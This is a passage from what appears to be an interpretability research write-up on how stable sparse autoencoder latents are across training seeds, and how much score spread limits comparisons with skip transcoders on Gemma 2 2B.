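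Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The latents could still get high detection scores, as in Heap and colleagues' study, but very few were stable across seeds. Checking stability across seeds can therefore reveal a problem that high interpretability scores can hide.

If a new seed replaced all 16,384 latents with others of the same overall quality, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.16, the dictionary's average score would change by only about 0.002. A larger change would require something that affects many latents at once, such as a training run that leaves half the latents dead.

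Measures that depend on a few latents can vary more. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds for sparse probing, which uses the single best latent for each concept. At that spread, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about ±0.07, or 7 points. In Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders led skip transcoders on sparse probing by 0.9 to 4.0 points. That lead could be chance in any one layer, although it appeared in all three layers tested.
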